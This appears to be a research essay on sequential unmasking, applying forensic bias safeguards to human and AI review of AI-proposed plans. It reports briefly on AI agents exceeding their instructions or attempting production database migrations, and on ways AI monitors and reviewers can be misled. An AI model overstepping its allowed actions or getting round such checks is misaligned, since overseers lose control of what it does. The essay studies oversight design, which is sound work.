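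Context is most clearly necessary when a court wants to know how DNA got somewhere. Suppose a suspect's DNA is on the handle of a knife, and he says he cooked with it the day before the stabbing. Whose DNA it is no longer matters much, and the scientist has to judge how probable the result would be if the suspect had stabbed someone and how probable it would be if he had only cooked. As the Netherlands Forensic Institute's *Collecting information about the origin of DNA traces* (2023) explains, this means assigning probabilities to the transfer, persistence and recovery of DNA, and to the amount of unrelated DNA already there. The scientist needs information about the case to do that. Here, it would help to know whether anyone washed the knife between the cooking and the stabbing.

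This information passes Thompson's test of relevance, but it doesn't have to come first. The Netherlands Forensic Institute's *An activity-level evaluation by a forensic expert* (2023) places such evaluations mainly late in a case, whereas early forensic work helps identify people and form scenarios. A laboratory could finish and file its reading of the DNA profile before any scientist hears about the onions, so sequencing seems to lose very little in this kind of work.

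### Disagreement over relevance and order

Before a laboratory can hide irrelevant information, its staff have to agree on what is irrelevant. Gardner, Kelley and colleagues surveyed analysts in several forensic disciplines for *What do forensic analysts consider relevant to their decision making?* (2019). Most did not consider information about the suspect or the victim essential to their work, but analysts otherwise differed considerably over what was relevant, both between disciplines and within the same one. Gardner and colleagues concluded that each discipline needs to decide what is task-relevant before anyone can manage context properly.

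If two fingerprint examiners in one laboratory disagree about what information they need, the case manager has to either prepare a different file for each or give both everything that either one wants. The second option is easier, but it undoes some of the blinding.

People who agree on what is relevant can still disagree about the order in which to examine it. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* reports a survey of 52 legal psychologists with a median of 14 years' experience as expert witnesses. The psychologists imagined assessing a young child's statement in a sexual abuse case. The file held a video recording of the police interview with the child, a word-for-word transcript of it, and a written statement from the suspect.

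Nineteen would read the transcript, then watch the recording, and leave the suspect's statement until last. Sixteen would watch the recording before reading the transcript, and also leave the statement until last. The other 17 chose one of four other orders, said it depends on the case, or had no fixed order. Only three would start with the suspect's statement.

Both main groups had sensible reasons. Those who began with the recording called it the original and most accurate evidence, and thought it gave an unbiased picture of the interview. Some of the others avoided it because they feared the child's visible emotions might bias them. The researchers thought the LSU-E criteria favoured the recording. But the criteria conflict here, since a recording may be both the most objective item in the file and the most moving.

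Dror wants jurors to hear a recording before they read a transcript. He also suggests that someone judging a witness's credibility could read a transcript instead of watching a video, so as not to see the witness's race. The first recommendation suits making out what a person said and the second suits deciding whether to believe it, but a psychologist with an abuse case has to do both.

Reading the transcript first may not even protect against the bias that worried the psychologists. People find sad-looking children most credible, and the researchers cite work in which this effect was equally strong for transcripts, audio and video. If that holds in real cases, the order matters less than either group supposed.

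In DNA work the order is clearer, but laboratories differ over what goes into the first record. Brinkac and colleagues asked their 86 laboratories about the *analytical threshold*, the height a signal must reach before an analyst treats it as real. Default values ranged from 40 to 200 units. In the swab example, one laboratory would record a faint 22 with a height of 100 and another would not, before anyone had seen a suspect's profile. The comparison is inexact because a sensible threshold depends on the test kit and the machine.

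Other policies differed as well. Many laboratories set a *stochastic threshold*, a greater height below which they allow that the test may have missed the person's other allele. The defaults ranged from 150 to 1,250 units, and 24 laboratories didn't use one. Sixty-four laboratories stop or may stop work on a sample that contains too little DNA, and 22 never stop for that reason. These rules have nothing to do with suspects, so they don't introduce contextual bias, but they mean that a revision rule written for one laboratory could be too strict or too loose for another. For example, if a threshold has already removed every doubtful signal, the analyst has few tentative judgements left to revise.

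Fingerprint laboratories may differ just as much. Gardner, Neuman and Kelley (2023), in *What types of information can and do latent print examiners review?*, surveyed practising examiners because little was known about what information they have and what they routinely look at. A laboratory that doesn't know what information its own examiners have and use can't estimate the cost of changing that.

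### Official guidance

In 2015 the US National Commission on Forensic Science endorsed the principle behind these safeguards, that examiners should base their analysis only on task-relevant information. Its definition of "task-relevant" came from a subcommittee whose members did not all support it, and laboratories in other countries are not obliged to use it.

More recent guidance imposes few requirements. CSAFE's 2025 guide gives laboratories the LSU-E worksheet, with examples and training materials, and lets them decide how to use it. INTERPOL's guidelines on disaster victims are widely accepted but not compulsory, and in Nepal the two teams at first had no agreed practice for communicating with each other. *Decision-making at the crime scene* found no current guidelines on what investigators should hear before they arrive at a scene.

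In 2026 the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner found that disclosure rules prevent defence fingerprint experts from working blind. No laboratory can solve this legal problem by hiring a case manager. The rules exist for a good reason, since the defence needs to know what the prosecution's examiners did. A defence expert could still choose to study the mark before opening the rest of the file, which would cost nothing but would depend entirely on self-discipline.

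Keeping honest records may also hurt laboratories in court. According to Dror, laboratories are reluctant to carry out research and validation studies because they fear that lawyers will use any admission of bias against them. He adds that some have stopped such studies midway because the data looked bad. If an examiner's first record differs from the final report, a defence lawyer can ask about the differences, even if the examiner had a good reason for every change. A laboratory that keeps detailed first records could therefore face harder questions than one that keeps none, and its examiners would have an incentive to write first records too vague to contradict.

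## Experiments on staged disclosure with AI systems and their users

Several research groups have tested whether people judge better if they commit to an answer before seeing an AI's answer. These experiments resemble staged disclosure because the AI's answer is withheld at first, but most involve diagnoses or documents rather than plans. Other experiments vary the information an AI reviewer gets about the work it is judging.

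*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) distinguishes four outcomes when a person's first answer and the AI's advice disagree. Someone with the right answer can keep it or wrongly give it up, and someone with the wrong answer can adopt the AI's or wrongly keep their own. A safeguard that makes people less likely to change their answers will reduce the first kind of mistake and increase the second. If the person and the AI agree from the start, nobody can tell whether the advice had any influence.

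### Recording an answer before seeing the AI's

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) reports an early test with experts. Nineteen veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's assessment alongside the X-ray. The other eight recorded their own diagnoses first, then saw the AI's assessment and could revise.

When the AI flagged a finding, radiologists who saw the flag immediately agreed with it 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who made their own diagnosis first. The second group made little use of the AI, changing 70 of 10,560 diagnoses and only about 5% of those that disagreed with it. In the forensic risk scale experiment, by contrast, most people deviated from the scale's result after reading irrelevant details.

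The radiologists' firmness did not make them more accurate. Overall accuracy was 91% for those who saw the AI's assessment at once and 90% for those who gave their own first, while the AI alone scored 94%. On findings where experts usually agree, giving their own assessment first seemed to help radiologists when the AI was wrong (66% accuracy versus 62%) and to hurt when it was right (94% versus 96%). With so few radiologists, these differences could be due to chance.

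An example shows why the order mattered so little. Suppose a radiologist is right on 90 of 100 findings and the AI on 94. They might both be right on 86, the AI alone on 8, the radiologist alone on 4, and neither on 2. A radiologist who always deferred to the AI would gain 8 correct answers and lose 4, a net gain of 4. Deferring at random in half of their disagreements would give an expected net gain of 2. Unless people can tell good advice from bad, following the AI can change their accuracy by at most the gap between its accuracy and theirs. If the AI were right on only 80 findings, following it would do harm, and answering before seeing its advice would protect against that.

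Average accuracy can also be the wrong measure for reviewing plans. A proposer's rationale almost always argues for approval. If 95 of 100 plans are sound, an evaluator who approves all of them is right 95% of the time but catches none of the five bad ones.

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which seventy doctors worked through written cases with a customised version of GPT-4, an OpenAI language model. Some doctors saw the model's diagnoses before answering, while others answered first, using ordinary reference sources, and then revised or kept their answers after seeing the model's.

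The doctors who gave their own assessment first scored 75% before seeing the AI's analysis and 82% afterwards. Those who saw the analysis at the start scored 85%. The difference between the two orders was not statistically significant, and the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 8 points in favour of seeing the AI's analysis first to 2 points against. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, doctors who saw the analysis first scored about 9 points higher. The AI alone averaged 87%, so this is roughly what one would expect when the adviser is better than the person.

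Doctors who went first also made useful revisions. Their scores on the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. Their revisions may have been more useful than the radiologists' because the radiologists saw only a flag and a confidence score, while the doctors saw where they and the AI disagreed, with evidence for and against each diagnosis. The doctors also had more room to improve, which may explain some of the difference. If the explanations did help, that is a reason to show an evaluator the rationale eventually.

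*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) reports a less encouraging pattern in simulated medical emergencies. People who answered before seeing the AI's recommendation mostly ignored bad advice, but they also ignored a lot of good advice. When the recommendation was right, 15 answers changed from wrong to right, but 51 wrong answers stayed wrong, and another 15 changed to a wrong answer. When the recommendation was wrong, 29 correct answers stayed correct and two changed to wrong ones.

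### Cognitive forcing

Making people answer before seeing an AI's advice is one of several *cognitive forcing* methods, which interrupt quick agreement and make people think. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) compared three such methods with two ordinary ways of explaining an AI's advice, in an experiment with 199 people. Cognitive forcing reduced overreliance on the AI compared with the explanations. The benefit was greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking, which is a drawback for a safeguard meant to catch inattentive reviewers.

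Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three forcing methods failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations. The methods worked especially badly for people who dislike effortful thinking. *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025) tested a related method on 233 people, splitting a fact-checking task into steps they could inspect. This method did not improve their overall performance, but it helped when the AI's advice was misleading.

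Some people may also resent the extra work. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that the methods that reduced overreliance most in earlier research were often those people found frustrating or cumbersome. If a company adopted such a method, its reviewers could end up typing a token first answer just to see the AI's.

### Time and confidence

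Judging a case before seeing the AI's analysis takes extra time, but less than one might expect. The radiologists averaged about 190 seconds per X-ray in either order. The doctors who saw the AI's analysis first took 631 seconds per case, and those who judged first took 688, a difference that could be due to chance. Excluding six doctors who had not followed the instructions widened the gap to 92 seconds, which was statistically significant.

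These people had enough time to form a view of their own. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, tested what happens when people don't have enough time. In a preregistered experiment, 393 people read conflicting documents about a local issue and wrote an essay defending a decision. They had 10 or 30 minutes, and a chatbot that had the documents was available for all, part or none of that time. The essay score mainly reflected the number of valid arguments.

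| Chatbot available | Average score, 10 minutes | Average score, 30 minutes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First third of the time | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Final third of the time | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 |

People given 10 minutes wrote the worst essays when they started alone and got the chatbot late. With 30 minutes, late access led to essays about as good as those written without a chatbot, and apparently better than those written with one from the start. The differences among the 30-minute groups were not individually significant, but the reversal between the two time limits was. Essays written with late access were also less one-sided than those written without a chatbot, and contained about as many arguments. A human evaluator with a long queue of plans is closer to the 10-minute condition, and may do worse if required to form an independent view first.

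Commitment also depends on how sure people are. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) looked at 206 disagreements between an AI and 27 people, who had rated their confidence from 1 to 5 before seeing its answer. Each extra point of confidence cut the odds of adopting the AI's answer by about 42%. If someone at one level would switch half the time, someone a point higher would switch about 37% of the time. This held after the researchers accounted for whether the person's answer and the AI's were correct, so confidence made people harder to move whether or not they were right. LSU would add scrutiny for changes to confident judgements, which people already resist changing.

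In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people who spent twice as long on their first decision were 18% less likely to switch to the AI's answer. Written explanations made switching more likely, though this effect was smaller among people already familiar with AI.

Whether an explanation helps seems to depend on how easily people can check it. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the task alone. A rationale that includes the file counts the AI compared should therefore be more useful to an evaluator than a statement that the copy is complete.

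People can reach similar accuracy with different kinds of AI support but make their decisions differently. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) compared AI recommendations with "hypothesis-driven" support, which helps people weigh the possible answers themselves. Overall accuracy was similar, but people who saw recommendations became more willing to say yes, while those with hypothesis-driven support showed no detectable change in their threshold. The shift toward yes resembles Thompson's model of examiners who relax their threshold for a match. Decisions took 48.5 seconds with hypothesis-driven support and 28.9 seconds with recommendations.

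### Summaries before evidence

*First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether order also matters when shoppers see both an AI summary and the kind of material it summarises. In the preregistered experiment, 278 people rated four products after seeing a description, then again after each of two further sources, an AI summary of customer reviews and a set of actual reviews. The researchers varied the order of the two sources and whether each was positive or negative.

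On a five-point scale, the AI summary shifted people's attitudes by about 0.9 points when it came before the reviews and 0.4 points when it came after. The reviews had about the same influence in either position. People consistently rated the reviews as more helpful than the summaries, even where the summaries had influenced them more, so they would presumably have been poor judges of whether they needed protection from the summaries' influence.

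The experiment suggests that reading the underlying material first weakens a summary's influence, even when people know they will see both. It can't show that reading the reviews first produced better decisions, because the researchers created the opposing summaries by reversing the claims in real ones, and there was no correct rating for a dog leash.

### Labels shown to AI reviewers and human reviewers

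The experiments so far tested people, but AI models can also review work. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues, 2026) tested how AI reviewers respond to information that accompanies the work. Scientific conferences increasingly require authors to state how they used AI. The researchers took 150 papers submitted to ICLR, a major machine learning conference, and changed only that statement. Six AI reviewers then produced 23,652 reviews.

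Statements that AI had helped with writing, code or research did not significantly change any reviewer's rating, compared with a statement that the authors had used no AI. Stronger statements did make a significant difference, such as one saying that an AI agent had planned and run the experiments while the authors checked each step, and another saying that AI had done everything. The table gives the average change on a 0 to 10 scale. The researchers asked most reviewers for either a rating alone or a written review followed by a rating.

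| AI reviewer | AI agent, rating alone | AI agent, after a written review | AI did everything, rating alone | AI did everything, after a written review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jev | −0.11 | not tested | −2.42 | not tested |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | −0.13 | −0.04 | −0.45 | −0.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −0.19 | −0.13 | −0.37 | −0.27 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −0.14 | −0.03 | −4.12 | −0.51 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.09 | +0.03 | −0.42 | −0.47 |
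| Gemini 4 Argon | −0.48 | −0.32 | −0.52 | −0.43 |

Every reviewer penalised papers that AI had supposedly written alone, but only Jev, Sonnet and Argon significantly penalised the agent statement. Jev is a decision model that returns a probability for each possible rating, and its figures here use the most likely rating. Even a small penalty can get a paper rejected. In a simulated conference that accepted the top 27.4% of papers, the share of initially accepted papers that these three rejected on a second review was 8 to 18 percentage points higher with the agent statement than without it.

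A reviewer might reasonably suspect that experiments run by an agent contain more hidden errors. Leysen and colleagues reply that the AI reviewers lowered their ratings without checking the code or data. They suggest that conferences require the statement but consider withholding it from the AI reviewer, which would be blinding rather than sequencing.

The table also shows that for the five language models, the penalty was smaller after a written review in nine of ten comparisons, and for Flash it fell from 4.12 points to 0.51. Perhaps describing a paper's strengths and weaknesses ties the rating more closely to the paper's content. But the reviewers could see the statement throughout, and some also did more reasoning before a written review, so the smaller penalty isn't evidence for sequencing.

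Written justifications don't reliably reveal this kind of influence. Leysen and colleagues cite a study in which AI judges preferred answers labelled as written by an expert or a human, yet did not mention the label in their explanations. To detect it, an auditor would have to compare judgements made with and without the label.

Human reviewers respond to labels too. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) asked 447 software engineers at Microsoft to review the same four pieces of code, which produced 1,788 reviews. They randomly varied whether the author appeared to be junior or senior and whether the author had used AI. Engineers rated code from a "senior" author as better (by 0.15 on a standardised scale) and its author as more competent (by 0.18). Disclosing AI use had no detectable effect on either rating.

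Almost all of these engineers themselves used AI to write code, so people elsewhere may react differently. The disclosure also described AI as a tool a person had used, and the AI reviewers had not penalised that kind of use either.

The seniority label did not change how many comments engineers left on the code. They may have noticed the same problems and judged them more leniently when the author was senior, much as context in the forensic credibility experiment shifted the overall verdict but not the individual scores. But the number of comments only roughly reflects what reviewers noticed.

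### AI models given someone else's reasoning

A rationale, unlike a label, carries an argument, and the closest test of how models respond to one comes from medicine. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, gave 61 published cases to 21 variants of eight models. Each variant diagnosed each case both with and without a clinician's reasoning attached. The reasoning was either an expert's and included the correct diagnosis, or misleading and left it out. The models were instructed to do their own analysis regardless.

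With expert reasoning, models listed the correct diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often on average. Some of this gain was copying, since the answer was in the text. With misleading reasoning, they listed it 5.4 points less often on average, but the loss varied widely between models. OpenAI's GPT-4o lost 29.8 points, while a version of Google's Gemini 3 Pro had no measurable loss. GPT-5 lost 10.4 points without extended reasoning and 1.7 to 4.4 points with more reasoning, although extra reasoning did not reduce the loss in every model family. Newer models may be even more resistant.

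The misleading clinicians also recommended harmful next steps. GPT-4o repeated 77.8% of the steps that independent doctors had placed in the most dangerous category, meaning they could lead to death. Running each model 20 times and keeping only recommendations that appeared in more than half the runs cut the average repetition rate for this category from 32.1% to 5.3%. A majority vote removes occasional errors, but it keeps any error that the reasoning consistently induces and could also discard good advice that appears only occasionally.

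Lopez and colleagues also found a simpler remedy. When told in the prompt that the clinician was uncertain, three models recovered accuracy they had lost to the misleading reasoning and kept the benefit of expert reasoning. A system could likewise present a proposer's rationale as a claim that may be wrong.

The trial with 70 doctors shows that protecting doctors from the AI's influence can expose the AI to theirs. Doctors who answered first pasted their answers into the AI system before it produced its own analysis. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor went first, against 3% when the AI went first. The model moved toward the doctor's view even though Everett and colleagues had told it to work independently. The obvious fix is to give the AI the case without the doctor's answers, so that each forms a view before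 seeing the other's.

### Carry-over within a conversation

Even when nobody offers an opinion, a model's earlier messages can affect its later judgements. In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) asked 12 models whether code was ready for use, whether forum comments were appropriate and whether meals were healthy. Each model judged an item either in a fresh conversation or after 5 to 50 questions and answers about other items. The experiment used 84,088 model calls.

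A history of earlier verdicts changed the models' usual answer in about 15% of comparisons. The average shift was 5 percentage points overall and 11 in code review. As with smudged fingermarks, doubtful cases were the most affected, with a shift of about 14 points on the items the models were least sure about and 4 on those they always answered the same way in a fresh conversation. A history of five answers had about as much effect as a history of fifty.

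The direction of the shift is harder to establish. Temkit describes the models as leaning toward "no" after any history, even a balanced one. But by the paper's definition of its bias score, the negative score after a mostly-no history means that models said "no" less often. A follow-up on code review measured the probabilities of two small models directly and found that mostly-yes and mostly-no histories both raised the chance of a "yes". A model partway through a batch of code reviews may therefore become more lenient.

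The overall effect could also be smaller than reported. About 7% of responses gave no clear yes or no, and the effect almost disappears under the least favourable assumptions about them. Temkit's main recommendation, to judge each item in a fresh conversation, is sensible whatever the direction of the bias.

These histories concerned other items. In staged disclosure, the earlier message would be the model's own verdict on the same plan, which seems likely to matter more. The model could defend a hasty objection even after seeing a rationale that resolves it. A model that gives way to any argument might instead be little affected by its earlier verdict. When simulated clinicians argued with models over several turns, Lopez and colleagues found some models highly conformist and others dogmatic.

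### Separate copies and an untested sequence

A fingerprint examiner who has heard about a confession can't forget it when asked, but an operator can clear a model's conversation or give two copies of the model different material. This makes real blinding much easier with models, as long as the material itself doesn't reveal the withheld information. In the experiment with conference papers, a few papers mentioned AI use elsewhere, and the AI reviewers noticed the discrepancy.

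If the conversation is cleared between stages, any benefit of staged disclosure has to come from comparing the verdicts given at each stage. Suppose one copy of an AI system records a verdict on a plan, and a fresh copy then reads the plan and the rationale together. The fresh copy has never seen the first verdict, so that verdict cannot protect its judgement. It is in the same position as an evaluator who saw everything at once.

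An operator could instead show the second copy the first record. That copy might then defer to the record's conclusion, like a verifier who knows what a colleague concluded. Continuing the original conversation raises the same problem, because the model's own earlier words could influence it.

Comparing verdicts also requires knowing how often a reviewer changes its verdict on the same material. Leysen and colleagues had every AI reviewer rate each version of a paper twice, and the two ratings differed in 5% to 38% of cases, depending on the reviewer and the setting. If a model changes its verdict on 10% of plans when it reviews them again, and on 16% when it also reads the rationale, the rationale probably accounts for about 6 percentage points. Running extra copies of a model makes this inconsistency easy to measure, but the copies aren't a panel of independent experts.

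None of these experiments tests the full sequence, in which a model judges a plan, proof or code change, records its verdict, reads the author's explanation and then judges again. A proper test would need the same three groups as the forensic sequencing experiments, and plans with known flaws, including some with persuasive but false rationales. It would also compare continuing the conversation with starting a fresh one.

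Leysen and colleagues paid an average of 5.8 cents per review, so 2,000 reviews in each of four conditions would cost about $460. Most of the effort would go into assembling the plans and establishing which ones should fail.

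## A staged procedure for reviewing AI-proposed plans

No published proposal seems to apply sequential unmasking to the plans of AI systems. The nearest designs either withhold the proposer's reasons permanently or show them from the start. Anthropic's check for Claude Code never receives them. Its two stages, a quick filter and a slower review of whatever the filter flags, work from the same material. *Evaluation-as-Search* (2026) describes a system for testing meeting assistants in which the evaluator receives a transcript, a question and an answer, but not the reasons for asking the question. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a critic in Google's browser that can veto an AI agent's actions. The critic receives only metadata about each action, so that a malicious web page cannot influence it directly. OpenAI's reviewer for its coding agent,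 Codex, receives more, including the agent's visible messages and the results of its earlier steps.

Software for grading AI output doesn't use staging either. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (Gozel, 2026) examined 24 standard set-ups for AI judges from eight widely used frameworks. None made the judge commit to its own answer before seeing the one it was grading.

The procedure below is therefore a construction from forensic practice and the experiments on AI review. Nobody has tested it as a whole.

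### Matching the forensic roles and materials

| Forensic work | Plan review | Where the match is loose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trace evidence | The steps of the plan | A proposer chooses its steps, but nobody designs a smudge |
| The surface a mark came from | The user's goal and the state of the systems involved | Some of these facts come from the proposer and may be false |
| Reference material | The proposer's arguments | An evaluator can often judge a plan without them |
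| A colleague's conclusion | The proposer's confidence or an earlier approval | An approval may also show what the user agreed to |
| Case manager | A person or program that sorts the material and releases it | A program can do this for every plan at little cost |
| Examiner | Evaluator | The evaluator may also make the final decision |
| Blind verification | A second evaluator who does not know the first verdict | Two copies of one model share the same weaknesses |

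The most important weakness in the analogy is that the proposer's arguments correspond only loosely to forensic reference material. A fingerprint examiner eventually has to see the suspect's print, but if an evaluator can judge a plan without the proposer's arguments, hiding them permanently may work better than delaying them.

The five levels of biasing information that Dror and colleagues described also apply to plan review. Persuasive wording inside a step can bias an evaluator, just as the threat in a threatening letter can bias a forensic examiner. An evaluator that has just approved 200 plans may expect the next one to be fine, and an evaluator built by the proposer's developer may share the proposer's assumptions.

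### Facts, arguments and signals

A rationale usually mixes several kinds of material, sometimes in one sentence. An AI might write, "The copy is complete and a reviewer approved a similar move in spring, so deleting the old database now is the cheapest option." Whether the copy is complete is a fact the evaluator can check. The claim that deletion is the cheapest option is an argument. The approval in spring is a signal, which might make the plan look safer but gives no information about its steps.

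An evaluator needs to know the goal, the constraints (such as a deadline, or data that must not be lost) and the assumptions that have to be true for the plan to work. More information of this kind seems to help. OpenAI found that an AI code reviewer caught more critical problems, with fewer false alarms, when it could read the whole codebase and run code instead of seeing only the proposed change. Anthropic improved its check mainly by giving it more information about the system it protects, such as whether a code repository is public. On a set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the improved check caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught.

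But adding the agent's own messages and the results of its earlier steps made Anthropic's check worse at catching agents that exceeded their instructions. This may be because the messages came from the agent under review, while the helpful facts came from the system. Anthropic added the messages and results together, though, so the test can't separate their effects. A cautious case manager would take facts directly from the system where possible and label as unchecked anything that only the proposer has claimed.

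The proposer's arguments are its reasons for preferring this plan to another or for considering a risk acceptable. They can be useful, because the proposer may point out a danger in the alternative the evaluator had in mind. The evaluator should read them only after it has the facts needed to test them.

Signals that can bias a reviewer include the proposer's confidence, the proposer's reputation and other reviewers' verdicts. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026) identifies three similar sources of bias in AI code review: who wrote the code, the wording of the task, and the results of earlier analyses.

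Some approvals are facts that the evaluator needs, so the case manager should take care in deciding which to withhold. When Anthropic examined dangerous actions that its check had let through, the check had usually detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. In some cases the user had approved a similar action earlier. The case manager should therefore pass on the user's exact words so that the evaluator can see what the user agreed to. The case manager can leave out another reviewer's approval of a different plan.

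### A database migration from start to finish

Anthropic's log of its agents' mistakes includes attempts to run migrations on a production database, the kind that real customers depend on. The following example is invented. An online shop asks an AI system to move its orders to a new database without losing any, and the proposer produces four steps:

1. At 1:00 a.m., copy every order from the old database.
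2. Load the copy into the new database and check that every copied order arrived.
3. At 3:00 a.m., switch the website to the new database.
4. Delete the old database.

In the rationale, the proposer says that the shop will keep the 1:00 copy on a separate server for 90 days. The proposer argues that running both databases side by side could give two customers the same order number, and that few people shop at night. The proposer also reports being 97% confident and says that a reviewer approved a similar migration in spring.

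The case manager sorts this material and gives the evaluator only the four steps and the shop's request. The evaluator then writes the first record, predicting that after 3:00 the website will show every order placed before 1:00 and raising three objections, each with a level of confidence. The evaluator is highly confident that the plan will lose orders placed between 1:00 and 3:00, because they go only into the old database, which step 4 deletes. The check in step 2 would not detect this loss, since it compares the new database with the copy. The evaluator is less confident that the deletion would leave the shop unable to return to the old database, because a backup may exist. The evaluator also suspects, with low confidence, that running both databases for a week would be safer than switching all at once.

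At the end of the record, the evaluator asks whether the website takes orders overnight and whether the shop has a tested backup. It provisionally rejects the plan as written.

The case manager looks up the answers and releases them before any arguments. They show that the website takes orders all night, that the shop keeps copies for 90 days, and that staff restored a database from one on Monday. The evaluator updates its record, then reads the arguments and updates it again.

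| Objection | First record | After the facts | After the arguments | Logged cause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The plan loses orders placed between 1:00 and 3:00 | High confidence | Confirmed | Stands | The website takes orders all night |
| The shop has no way back after the deletion | Low confidence | Withdrawn | Withdrawn | Staff have tested restoring from a copy |
| A sudden switch is riskier than running both databases | Low confidence | Unchanged | Withdrawn | Both databases could issue the same order number |

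The shop asked not to lose any orders, so the argument that few people shop at night doesn't change the evaluator's judgment. The evaluator sends the plan back and asks the proposer to pause new orders from 1:00 until the switch. An evaluator who had read that argument first might have assumed the proposer had already dealt with the gap.

The log also lets an auditor count how many objections an evaluator dropped because of a fact and how many because of an argument alone. An evaluator that often drops confident objections after reading arguments may be too easy to persuade. Someone can also compare the predictions with what later happened.

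The record is only worth auditing if nobody can change it afterwards. *Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (2026) describes a scheme in which AI judges lock in their scores cryptographically before learning which model produced each answer. Each judge first publishes a code calculated from its scores, then later reveals the scores so that anyone can check that they produce the same code. Within one company, a log that the evaluator can't edit would probably be enough.

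Each plan should get a fresh conversation, since Temkit found that a model's earlier verdicts can shift its later ones. Later stages should cover only the objections already on record and any new problem that a fact reveals. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which a second round of review increased false alarms by 62% without finding more errors. The paper does not rely on that result, but the result is a reason not to ask a model to search for faults again at every stage.

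### Three rules for using the first record

Under an *advisory rule*, the same evaluator makes the first record, reads everything else and then decides freely. The two experiments in which sequencing failed are direct evidence against this rule. An advisory record may still help an auditor, but there is little reason to expect it to protect the final judgement.

A *reversal rule* adds a check whenever an evaluator drops a confident objection. It is modelled on the blind review suggested in LSU for changes to confident judgements. Suppose the evaluator in the migration example decided that losing a few night-time orders was acceptable after all. A second evaluator would then receive the steps, the facts and the objection, but would not see the arguments or be told that the first evaluator had changed its mind. If the second evaluator upheld the objection, a person would decide.

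Neither experiment tested the reversal rule, so their null results provide little evidence about it. The rule also applies at the final step, where most of the bias seemed to enter. But it doesn't address faults missing from the first record, and an evaluator could avoid the extra check by never recording high confidence.

A *split rule* uses two evaluators from the start. A blind evaluator gets the steps and the facts, an informed evaluator also gets the arguments, and a person reviews any plan on which the two disagree. The risk scale experiment gives this rule some support, since people who never saw the irrelevant details stayed closer to the scale. But those details were useless by design, while a proposer's arguments may be sound, so the blind evaluator will sometimes object for no good reason. The person who settles the disagreement should read both evaluators' records before the arguments.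 Neither evaluator should see the other's verdict, because in a pilot Song describes, later reviewers who could see earlier conclusions only confirmed them.

Some disagreements will be noise, because AI reviewers don't always give the same verdict twice. A company would have to measure this inconsistency before treating a disagreement as evidence that the arguments had misled someone.

One study also supports making a first answer binding. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) tested AI judges on wrong answers to school mathematics problems. A judge told to work out the solution with the proposed answer in view accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers, compared with 1.2% for a judge that had to commit to its own answer first and could accept only a matching one. This benefit is far larger than any found in forensic experiments on sequencing, probably because the judge could not change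 its answer.

That method doesn't transfer directly to plans, because two good migration plans can have different steps. Before seeing the proposer's plan, an evaluator could instead list what any acceptable plan must achieve. For the shop, one requirement might be that every order placed before the switch reaches the new database. The evaluator would reject any plan that failed this requirement, whatever arguments the proposer made for it.

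For AI evaluators, the split rule seems best, because an extra copy of a model costs a few cents and has not seen the arguments. But the split rule works through blinding, and the order of disclosure hardly matters. The reversal rule suits human evaluators better, because it needs a second person only occasionally.

### The cost of staging 1,000 plans

Published figures give only a rough idea of how much extra work staging would create. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see, but many of them presumably just want a different approach, so this is not the share of plans that are harmful. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes 10,000 actions by coding agents at OpenAI, of which only 720 needed review and 7 were denied by the AI reviewer. These were single actions, not whole plans, and a denial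 does not prove that the action would have done harm.

The following calculation therefore uses invented numbers. People review 1,000 plans, 20 of which are harmful, and staged review follows the reversal rule.

| | Ordinary review | Staged review | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Review time | 167 hours (10 minutes each) | 217 hours (13 minutes each) | 50 hours more |
| Harmful plans caught, out of 20 | 14 | 16 | 2 more |
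| Sound plans delayed, out of 980 | 10 | 30 | 20 more |

If each delay takes up two hours of work, the 20 extra delays take up 40 hours. Together with the review time, staging requires 90 hours and catches two more harmful plans, or 45 hours for each. Staging is therefore worthwhile if the average harmful plan would take more than 45 hours of work to repair. It would be worthwhile for a migration whose failure would take five people two full days, or 80 hours of work, to repair, but not for plans whose worst outcome is an hour spent correcting a web page.

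The result depends heavily on staging catching two extra harmful plans. If it caught only one, the break-even point would double to 90 hours. If the null results apply here and it caught none, the company would have spent 90 hours and gained only better records.

A company can improve this trade-off by staging only the risky plans. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 plans involve something irreversible, and these include 15 of the 20 harmful ones. At the same rates as before, staging these 100 plans adds 5 hours of review and about 3.5 hours of delays, and catches 1.5 more harmful plans on average. The break-even point falls to less than 6 hours of damage per harmful plan.

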